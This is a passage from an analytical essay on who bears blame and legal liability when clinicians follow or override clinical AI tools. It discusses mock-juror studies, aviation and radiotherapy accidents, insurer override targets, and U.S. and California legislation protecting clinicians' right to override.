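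The design leaves out the borderline bleed because when doctor and AI agreed, the doctor went straight on to the next case, so a shared mistake never triggered a reminder. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that reminders might lose their effect as doctors got used to them, and ten cases are too few to tell whether they would.

Even with these limits, the trial weakens the hope that assigning responsibility to doctors will help them exercise it. Reminding a doctor to reconsider a specific disagreement takes little effort and seems to have helped. There is no sign that declaring the doctor responsible for everything helped, though it takes even less effort.

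### What the clinician knows and the AI doesn't

Defenders of clinical judgement can object that most of these experiments remove the doctor's main advantage, access to more information, by having the doctor and the AI read the same few paragraphs. In a hospital, the doctor can also see that the patient is grey and sweating, ask their daughter what happened, or remember them from last winter. If the AI lacks that information in practice, these experiments will underrate the doctor.

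*Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that reviews the record of a patient who has trouble walking even on level ground, and concludes that the patient can go home and have physiotherapy there. That might be right on the recorded data, but the record omits that the patient lives in a building without a lift, with stairs up to the front door and more stairs up to the bedroom. A nurse who has talked to the patient for five minutes may know this.

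An override of this kind is likely to be selective. The nurse overrides because she has a fact that would change the answer, not because she claims to weigh the same evidence better than the algorithm, and she will leave the recommendation alone when she has no such fact. That keeps *f* low even if *h* is modest, as with the reluctant clinician who outperformed the AI alone. It also fits the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining people with AI helped where the people had the stronger judgement.

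This reply is strong for discharge, for choosing a treatment, and for the sepsis patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid, but weaker for a faint bleed on a scan. The radiologist may know that the patient takes blood thinners or has had brain surgery, which is a reason to look harder, but has no information about what the image shows that the AI lacks. Clinicians' advantage could also shrink if hospitals give AI systems access to more of the record, although the record never includes everything a nurse notices.

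Clinicians may also overestimate what they know. The kidney doctors who passed over a correct diagnosis in 93 of 178 instances no doubt felt they had reasons. It would help if clinicians named the fact they were relying on. A colleague can check "She can't manage the stairs", but "I've seen a lot of these" may be either a good reason or the feeling that leads doctors to reject correct advice.

A specific fact also makes it easier to judge who is to blame. If the nurse knew about the stairs but followed the algorithm's recommendation to send the patient home, she ignored a clear reason to override it, and a patient who then falls has a fair complaint against her.

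## How blame falls on the clinician

The nurse who knew about the stairs would deserve some blame for the patient's fall. Critics of override rights worry more that clinicians who had no such reason to reject the AI's advice will become scapegoats because they had the final say. The radiologist signed the report, works in the building and could have written something else, while the family will probably never meet the engineer who chose the training scans. If people assign blame this way, the power to override may determine who gets blamed, whether or not that person deserves it. Evidence on whether people do assign blame this way comes from accidents, lawsuits and experiments with mock jurors.

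### Flight 447

The best-known version of the objection is Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots had control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose was soon so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, and whenever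 a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The pilots made a basic error, and Elish doesn't deny it. French investigators also cited the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. One CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

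Elish thinks the rules of aviation encourage this. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Regulators count the autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when an accident comes from the way pilot and software interact, the software counts as having worked properly and only the pilot can have failed. Elish therefore considers a moral crumple zone more than a scapegoat, because the rules themselves leave only one person to blame. A hospital that buys a tool as "decision support" and leaves the decision to the doctor has set up a similar arrangement.

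In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum, 225,000 euros. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026), and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the ruling contradicted both the prosecutors and the judges who had investigated the case. Blame can therefore move back to the companies, though here that took 17 years. "Solely" may be an overcorrection, since a manufacturer can be fully responsible for a crash that the pilots also helped cause.

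Sometimes the operator escapes blame from the start. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. The *New York Times* blamed the computer in a headline, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not tell anything was wrong, and that the accidents had been investigated for months before the public heard about them.

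The technicians also had no recommendation to reject, whereas a radiologist with the formal power to override an AI looks much more like someone who could have prevented the harm. A hospital that grants this power without the time or information to use it gives the radiologist only nominal control and may make a moral crumple zone more likely.

### Why English patients sue the clinician

Elish wrote about public perceptions and left legal liability aside. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about the law in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will take on liability for an AI's errors the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

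In one of their examples, a system recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes. Suppose the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the doctor doesn't know this because nobody has explained what data the developer used. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and the insulin harms the patient.

The patient's simplest claim is for professional negligence, and Berz (2026) sets out the test in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. If the doctor was negligent, the employer is also liable under the rule of vicarious liability, which gives the patient a defendant who can afford to pay.

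A claim against the developer is much harder. The patient has to identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the harm, which requires expensive experts and may be impossible with an opaque model. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for defective products without proving negligence, but Lawton and colleagues, writing in 2024, found that it suited AI badly:

- Software that comes without hardware does not appear to count as a product.
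- Courts judge the product as it was when the producer supplied the hardware, so faults from later updates or learning do not count.
- The producer has a defence if the state of the art at the time could not have revealed the defect.

A doctor found liable to a patient can try to recover some of the damages from the developer. But the doctor would have to prove that the developer was also liable to the patient, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims. The hospital has its own duty to patients, which it may have breached by failing to train staff. Lawton and colleagues still think the doctor is the easier target for a claim.

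A doctor who is easy to sue may still win the case, however. Berz considers a doctor who stops investigating because an AI tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended the tool, the doctor has at first sight acted reasonably. The doctor might still be negligent for using it on a kind of patient it wasn't designed for, or for ignoring other evidence of a tumour. This is close to Verdicchio and Perin's rule that a doctor may trust a tested tool until there is a sign of error.

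If there was no such sign, the claim against the doctor should fail, and so should the claim for vicarious liability, which depends on the doctor's negligence. The patient then gets nothing unless they have a case against the developer, or against the hospital for its own failings. A judge who wants the patient compensated may therefore be tempted to find a reasonable doctor negligent. This seems the most likely way for a liability sink to produce undeserved blame, but Lawton and colleagues describe a risk and do not show how often it happens.

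The rules of evidence may give patients some help. Berz describes a case in which a court treated an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise tests. A court might treat a patient's evidence similarly if a hospital or developer kept no proper record of what its tool recommended.

### Clinical software in court

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. In one, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), doctors used a heart disease screening program that gave a normal result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The doctors relied on the result, and the patient died weeks later.

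The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law and partly because its licence gave physicians the final decision. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* concludes that companies may reduce their legal risk by making clear that a tool supplements rather than replaces independent medical judgement.

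This is very close to what the critics fear, since the doctors' authority to reject the result helped the company that sold the software. But that alone doesn't make the doctors scapegoats, because a family history of heart defects should make a doctor look twice at a normal result. The doctors and the developer may all have been at fault. If so, the unfairness is that the developer did not have to answer that claim.

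Other developers have fared worse. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim about a drug-management program whose defective interface led doctors to think they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. The plaintiffs in that case could point to a specific flaw, but Mello and Guha find that plaintiffs struggle when they can show only that the software made an error, and AI makes it especially hard to show what caused the error. AI's uneven performance can also protect doctors. If a tool works well for most patients but badly for a few, it is difficult to prove that a doctor should have known it was unreliable for a particular patient.

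### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, so researchers have tested invented cases on members of the public. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed only in what they said about an AI, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who thought not, and so sided with the patient:

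| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse for missing a bleed that the AI had caught than for missing the same bleed without any AI. It made little difference if the AI missed the bleed too, since the drop from 56 to 50 per cent could be chance.

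Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is magic and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the tool with many false alarms, but it fits less well with the 1 per cent figure, which meant that the AI was almost always right when it cleared a scan. Perhaps participants reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good tool must have been hard to see. In the cancer case, disclosing the error rates moved opinion by only six or seven points, which could easily be chance with around 136 people in each group.

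It is also odd that the 50 per cent figure worked as an excuse. At Singapore General Hospital, about one head scan in ten shows a bleed. If half of a tool's alarms there were real, a scan that set off the alarm would be five times as likely as the average scan to show a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. A lawyer for the patient could use the same figure against a radiologist who dismissed the alarm quickly.

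Radiologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. An AI points out the abnormality before anyone has been harmed, and according to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images.

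Bernstein's group next varied whether the radiologist first looked at the scan without the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the CT scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors then give a blood-thinning drug, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Among the 142 participants told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent found a breach of duty. The figure was 52.9 per cent among the 140 told that the radiologist looked first without the AI and then again with it.

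The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking care, which is reasonable if blame depends on carelessness. But radiologists can't always choose to read a scan twice. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice must settle for itself, so a radiologist's liability may depend on a manager's decision. Singapore General Hospital sends the AI's alerts first, which gets urgent cases seen sooner but resembles the arrangement that participants judged more harshly.

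People also judge treatment decisions partly by whether the doctor followed the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision:

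| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

For the same dose and the same harm, a doctor who had gone against the AI scored 1.2 points lower. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). American participants ranked the four decisions in the same order, but the gap had shrunk to about 0.4 points, so the size of the effect varies. They also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject AI advice to give standard care than to accept it.

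### The incentive to go along

Arranged by the four outcomes, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Sided with the patient (bleed, cancer) | Reasonableness (standard dose, non-standard dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and the AI was right | No harm to judge | No harm to judge |
| Followed and the AI was wrong | 50.0%, 63.5% | 5.77, 5.09 |
| Overrode and the AI was wrong | No harm to judge | No harm to judge |
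| Overrode and the AI was right | 72.9%, 78.7% | 4.55, 3.87 |

A radiologist who rejects a false alarm spares the patient unnecessary tests, but that decision never comes before a jury. If the alarm was real, the radiologist is in a worse position than a colleague who missed the same bleed when the AI missed it too. The safest course for a radiologist who can't see what the AI has flagged is therefore to report a possible bleed or ask for another test. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this caution causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone. In the emergency case, a false report of bleeding could also keep a stroke patient from getting a drug they need.

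Radiologists have less incentive to agree with the AI when it has flagged nothing. Agreeing with an AI that missed the bleed gave the radiologist little or no protection, so a radiologist who notices a faint bleed on an unflagged scan has no legal reason to keep quiet about it. With chemotherapy, agreeing with the AI looked better whichever dose it recommended.

It is unclear how many doctors act on this incentive. They can do so only if they know about it, and journalists have begun to warn them, including Bettelheim and Owens in *Docs' AI risk* (2026). Many radiologists also seem willing to disagree with the software. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for brain bleeds. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false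 alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Even if they are right to dismiss most alarms, they may still face a jury for dismissing a real one.

A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* by Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers tries to explain why blame shifts towards physicians. Hospitals are adopting AI faster than lawmakers can regulate it. Until the law catches up, the researchers predict, liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, according to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025). They cite research in which people saw physicians as more liable than healthcare organisations, AI vendors or regulators. Hospitals also expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors and to know when to override it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that the researchers call this burden "almost superhuman". Patil told Jayson in *Guiding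 Doctors in the Age of AI* that people always assign blame after the fact, so administrators should do more to help doctors beforehand. They could, for example, track where a tool tends to succeed or fail and tell the doctors who use it.

The law requires clinicians to take reasonable care, not to be right every time, so "superhuman" overstates the legal standard. But ordinary people may expect more. More than half of Bernstein's participants sided against the radiologist even when the case involved no AI.

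### Vignettes are not verdicts

These experiments greatly simplify trials, since participants read a short story and answered on their own, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with one another. A competent defence lawyer would bring up the AI's false alarms, and in the brain-bleed case, mentioning them was enough to remove the penalty for contradicting the AI. Still, jurors' opinions affect more than the few cases that reach them because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the two sides negotiate a settlement with the likely verdict in mind.

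The experiments also start after the harm has happened, so they can't show whether AI makes a doctor more likely to be sued successfully overall. Suppose the AI had flagged every bleed the radiologist missed, so that patients won 72.9 per cent of cases instead of 56.3. If the tool also cut missed bleeds by a quarter, and patients sued as often after each miss, the radiologist would lose slightly fewer cases than before. Doctors may be better off with the tool even though each override is riskier.

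Some of the blame may also be deserved, because a radiologist who has seen an alarm has more reason to look again than one who hasn't. None of the five versions had a human colleague raise the alarm, so the study can't show whether participants blamed the radiologist for defying a machine or for ignoring a warning. "AI penalty" is a misleading name for the effect if they would have judged a radiologist just as harshly for dismissing a colleague's warning.

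On Berz's account of English law, a doctor who overrides a tool's advice can be negligent but is not automatically so. Berz thinks a duty to follow the advice can arise only if the tool was suitable for the patient, responsible medical opinion endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave that result. Even then, the doctor can defend the override with a good reason, such as the innocent explanation the radiologist found for the bright spot on looking again. A radiologist who was tired of alarms and dismissed this one has no such defence, though the hospital may share the fault if it had left a tool running that nobody believed.

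### Unfair blame and unfair cost

Defenders of the present arrangement can also say that clinicians rarely pay the damages themselves, because an employer or insurer does. This is a good reply to part of the liability sink argument. In England, much of the financial liability passes from the doctor to the hospital. But the hospital is vicariously liable only if the doctor is found negligent, so the doctor is still blamed when the hospital pays.

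Blame is unfair when it falls on someone who acted reasonably, and a loss is unfairly distributed when someone bears what others should have paid for or shared. Either can happen without the other. If a court finds a radiologist negligent for missing a bleed that hardly any competent colleague would have seen, and an insurer pays, the radiologist has been unfairly blamed but has lost no money. If the radiologist was careless but the developer had hidden a weakness in the tool, blaming the radiologist is fair but incomplete, and the hospital that pays the whole bill has a complaint against the developer. If everyone acted reasonably and no court awards damages, nobody is unfairly blamed, but the patient bears the whole loss.

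Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate contracts under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for misusing it. Such contracts could divide the cost more fairly, but they would not clear a radiologist whom a court had wrongly found negligent.

Insurance also does little for the distress that follows an error. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as possible "second victims" of the incidents they are involved in. Many feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, or take their own lives. The fear of being sued is a burden even without an error. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52 per cent named it as a source of stress.

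Some of this distress is natural in a conscientious person, like the sorrow of Williams's lorry driver. It becomes more troubling when others, or the doctor, mistake the doctor's guilt for proof of fault. After an ordinary error, clinicians often cope partly by learning from it and changing how they work. A doctor who followed an opaque tool may never find out why it was wrong, and Lawton and colleagues expect that many will conclude they shouldn't use it. If the tool had been catching bleeds that radiologists miss, later patients would be worse off for that decision.

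## Pressure to follow the AI, and laws that protect overriding

A doctor who no longer trusts a tool can stop following it only if the hospital allows it. Many hospitals formally do, but critics say that deadlines, targets and fear of discipline push clinicians to comply anyway. Clinicians have only nominal control if they lack the time, information or freedom to use their authority. Nominal control is a problem for the override argument, which requires that the clinician could have done otherwise. A radiologist who could have rejected the AI's score only by falling an hour behind, or by annoying a manager who counts disagreements, had less choice than the argument assumes.

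### Two sepsis alerts

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told the Associated Press in 2025 that hospital software had flagged a patient for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid immediately, but Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis, and failing kidneys cannot clear that much fluid. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. A nearby doctor stepped in, and the patient got a slow infusion instead.

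Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023 about a sepsis alert for one of her patients. She was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can disturb white blood cell counts much as an infection does. The hospital's rules let her override the alert if a doctor approved, but she said she could face discipline if she was mistaken. So she drew the patient's blood for a test she thought unnecessary, and the alert turned out to be wrong.

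Both stories come from the nurses themselves, and two stories can't show how common such pressure is. The hospitals also have some justification, since sepsis kills quickly, busy staff miss it, and a blood test is a small burden for catching it early. Requiring a doctor's approval resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule that a doctor who disagrees with an AI should consult a colleague. But Beebe needed approval only to disagree with the alert, not to follow it, and she mentioned no penalty for following it when it was wrong.

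### Targets at an insurer

Managers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them. The program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, the American insurer whose subsidiary ran the program. They allege that the company used the program's predictions to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the predictions. The news site STAT had reported that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length.

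For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, anyone who allowed one patient a longer stay would have had to shorten another patient's stay to compensate.

The families also allege that the program is wrong 90 per cent of the time, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They estimate that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure is a poor guide to the program's accuracy.

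UnitedHealth says that doctors, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are, the company's defence illustrates what critics call nominal control, because it relies on the judgement of people the company was punishing for exercising that judgement.

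### How far pressure excuses a clinician

Fear of a reprimand doesn't remove control the way a locked computer would. If no doctor had been nearby and Hart had given the fluid, he would have known that it might kill the patient, and most people expect a nurse to refuse in that situation even at some risk to the job. The supervising nurse would probably deserve more of the blame, but Hart would deserve some. Hardly anyone would blame Beebe for an unnecessary blood test. How far pressure excuses a clinician therefore seems to depend on what they stood to lose by resisting and how much harm they could foresee.

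Lack of time is a different kind of excuse. A nurse who is too rushed to read the note about dialysis doesn't see the danger, so she has no reason to resist. Her excuse is ignorance, which is a good excuse unless she could have found the time to read the note.

In either case, nominal control does not by itself create a responsibility gap. Somebody chose the target, wrote the disciplinary rule or cut the reading time, and could have foreseen that staff would stop checking. That person is a little like the captain who made Jim choose a prisoner. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the clinician is responsible for the result much more than the claim that somebody is.

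### Green's objection to rules requiring oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries and found two faults. The policies ask people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which, on the evidence, people do badly. They also legitimise flawed tools, because an agency that might otherwise have had to defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

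Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the plan.

Green was writing about government, but American medicine has a rule of roughly the kind he criticises. Software can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review its recommendations. The exemption requires that review be possible, but not that busy professionals do it or do it well. Hospitals may also have been readier to adopt the Epic Sepsis Model without an independent evaluation because a clinician would see every alert.

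Still, it is hard to tell how often oversight rules legitimise bad tools. A rule has this effect only if the hospital would have rejected the tool, or tested it harder, without the rule. The hospital might have bought the tool anyway and let it act alone. Hospitals can also both test a tool and have someone check its output. Green's proposal seems most useful as a reason to ask, of any law that relies on overrides, whether anybody has checked that clinicians in a particular hospital can catch the errors of the particular tool they use.

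### What makes an override usable

The cases and trials suggest five things that a clinician needs before the power to override is worth much:

- **Time.** The radiologist must have long enough to look at the images before signing, and a nurse long enough to read the chart.
- **Information.** They need to know what the tool is for, which patients it does badly on, and ideally how often its alarms are false.
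- **Competence.** They must be able to judge the case without the tool, or at least know when to ask somebody who can.
- **Safety from reprisal.** An honest, reasonable override must not cost them a shift, a promotion or a job.
- **Effect.** The override has to change what happens to the patient, and a pattern of overrides should reach someone who can fix or withdraw the tool.

Employers control most of this list. A law can forbid a manager from punishing a nurse and make a developer hand over test results, but it can't easily give a hospital more radiologists. A clinician who has all five can still be blamed. A radiologist with plenty of time, good information and a supportive manager has fewer excuses for accepting an obviously wrong score than a colleague without them.

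### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senate bill S. 2997 is the most detailed attempt so far to provide these conditions. Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output. It defines the software broadly, including programs based on practice guidelines as well as those that learn from data. The bill also covers insurers and the licensed professionals who make coverage decisions for them, so it would apply to at least some of the people whom UnitedHealth allegedly punished.

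Section 101 would require employers to adopt a policy that AI outputs do not replace a professional's independent judgement. The professional could override an output "in a timely manner" if, in their own judgement at the time, this was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would have to train staff in how the tool was developed, where it might be biased or unreliable, and when to override it. They would also have to set up a committee, with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, to meet every quarter, review how the policies were working and suggest improvements. Employers would also have to review complaints about outputs that staff frequently had to override.

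The same section restricts "override data", which includes any record of who followed the AI and who departed from it, even the audit trail that software creates automatically. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a particular professional, or about a group if its members could be identified. The bill does not forbid employers to collect the data, and does not specify whether sending it to the radiologist's manager counts as sharing. Employers could still study how well the AI performs.

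The two exceptions would let an employer share the data when telling a patient about a decision in their own care, and in a legal case about malpractice, negligence or another violation of law. The second exception is fair to patients, who could hardly prove what happened without the data. But it means a radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm leaves evidence for the patient's lawyer, and mock jurors judge such misses harshly. The data might sometimes help the radiologist instead, for example by showing that nearly all similar alarms that month were false.

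Section 201 would bar employers from taking "adverse employment action" against a professional because of an override that complied with section 101. These actions include dismissal, a bad performance review, a more burdensome schedule and the loss of admitting privileges. A professional could sue the employer directly or complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times that for repeat violations. Complaints to the department would use the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The professional would have to show only that the override contributed to the employer's decision. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the override.

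This protection is strong, perhaps too strong in one respect. Section 101 relies on the professional's own judgement, so it seems to cover a nurse who overrides an accurate tool in good faith, even if her overrides are usually wrong. The hospital could argue that it was disciplining her for poor care rather than for overriding, but the poor care would consist of the overrides.

Under section 303, nothing in the bill shields a professional from a patient's malpractice or negligence claim for care provided by overriding an output. A radiologist who wrongly dismissed an alarm might therefore keep their job but still lose a malpractice suit. That is defensible, since a patient harmed by a careless override deserves compensation as much as one harmed by any other carelessness.

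The bill offers even less to the radiologist who accepted a wrong low score. Section 201 protects people who override, so a hospital could still discipline someone for following the AI. If the patient's family sued, the radiologist would also have fewer excuses for not overriding, because the family's lawyer could point to a written right to override, training in when to use it and protection from reprisals.

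### California's two bills

California came closer to passing such a law. The California Nurses Association sponsored two bills on clinical AI in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had made their support for any presidential campaign by Newsom depend on a package of nine AI bills, and got seven of them.

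California's AB 1979, which Governor Newsom signed, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to take reasonable steps from 1 January 2027 to ensure that licensed professionals retain independent judgement when AI informs their care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law also bars these providers from letting AI independently perform functions legally reserved for licensed professionals, according to Azra Bihorac's article *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

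The bill's main duty changed considerably between April and July. The April version banned the use of AI to replace professional judgement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), and the committee proposed requiring instead that no clinical decision rest solely on the software's output. By July, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) summarised the duty as one to take reasonable steps. The committee's wording would have been hard to enforce, because a radiologist who glances at the score and signs can always claim to have looked at the images too. A duty on the hospital is easier to check, because an inspector can find out how many scans the rota allows per hour.

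How well AB 1979 protects overriding will depend largely on what courts and regulators count as reasonable steps. A hospital that allowed 40 seconds for each scan, or disciplined nurses for every mistaken override, would struggle to show that it had preserved independent judgement. But AB 1979 lacks the vetoed bill's protection from retaliation, so a nurse in Beebe's position would have to rely on a broad reading of its general duty.

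Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, did not claim that keeping a human involved was enough. In a statement that the committee printed, she cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 per cent. The experiment was evidently Jabbour and colleagues' test of a biased AI. A hospital could preserve those clinicians' independent judgement and still see the same drop in accuracy.

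Newsom also signed SB 503, which may do more about that problem. Reed Smith says developers will have to tell hospitals what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, how they evaluated it and what risks of bias they know of or could reasonably foresee. The firm says developers are generally unwilling to provide this information now. Because the information goes to the organisation that uses the tool, someone there would still have to pass the relevant parts on to the night shift.

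### The superseding-cause provision

The vetoed bill, AB 2575, had one part about lawsuits and another about discipline. The part about lawsuits concerned superseding causes, which are later events that the law treats as breaking the link between an earlier wrong and the harm. For example, if a builder carelessly leaves a hole in the pavement and a stranger deliberately pushes someone into it, the builder may escape liability because of the stranger's act.

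Suppose a developer carelessly trained a bleed detector on too few scans showing bleeds near the base of the skull. The tool gives such a scan a low score, the radiologist clears it, and the patient dies. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces, the family's claim against the developer would have gone like this:

1. The family argues that the developer was careless and that the low score helped to cause the death.
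2. The developer would like to reply that the radiologist should have overridden the score, and that this failure broke the link between the bad training and the death. If that argument succeeds, the developer owes nothing, however careless it was.
3. AB 2575 would have barred the developer from making that argument. It would have barred the hospital too, if the family sued it for having selected or deployed the tool.
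4. The developer could still argue that the radiologist was partly at fault, and the jury could divide the fault between them.
5. The developer could also dispute causation in other ways, for instance by showing that the patient would have died anyway. And it could offer evidence of reasonable precautions, such as a clear warning to the hospital about bleeds in that area.

If the jury put 60 per cent of the fault on the radiologist and 40 per cent on the developer, the developer would have to pay part of the damages. If the developer had won on a defence of superseding cause, it would have paid nothing. The provision therefore replaced an all-or-nothing defence with a division of fault, which fits Kiener's point that one person's responsibility does not remove another's.

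California law already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2575. The bill would also have stopped companies from escaping liability by putting the whole blame on the clinician.

The change might have been smaller than either side thought. Under California's standard jury instruction on superseding causes, jurors consider, among other things, whether the later conduct was highly unusual or extraordinary. Studies have repeatedly found that doctors often follow wrong advice from an AI, so a developer would struggle to show that doing so was extraordinary. In many cases the defence should fail under existing law. The bill would still have spared patients the cost of litigating it. But it let defendants keep presenting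 evidence about causation and foreseeability, and some would probably have tried to use that evidence to make the same argument.

It also exempted malpractice actions against licensed people who provide direct care. A doctor who had chosen the tool for a small practice could presumably still have used the defence when a patient sued for malpractice, for example by blaming a nurse who failed to override the tool. It is less clear how the exemption would have worked when a patient sued the doctor and the developer together.

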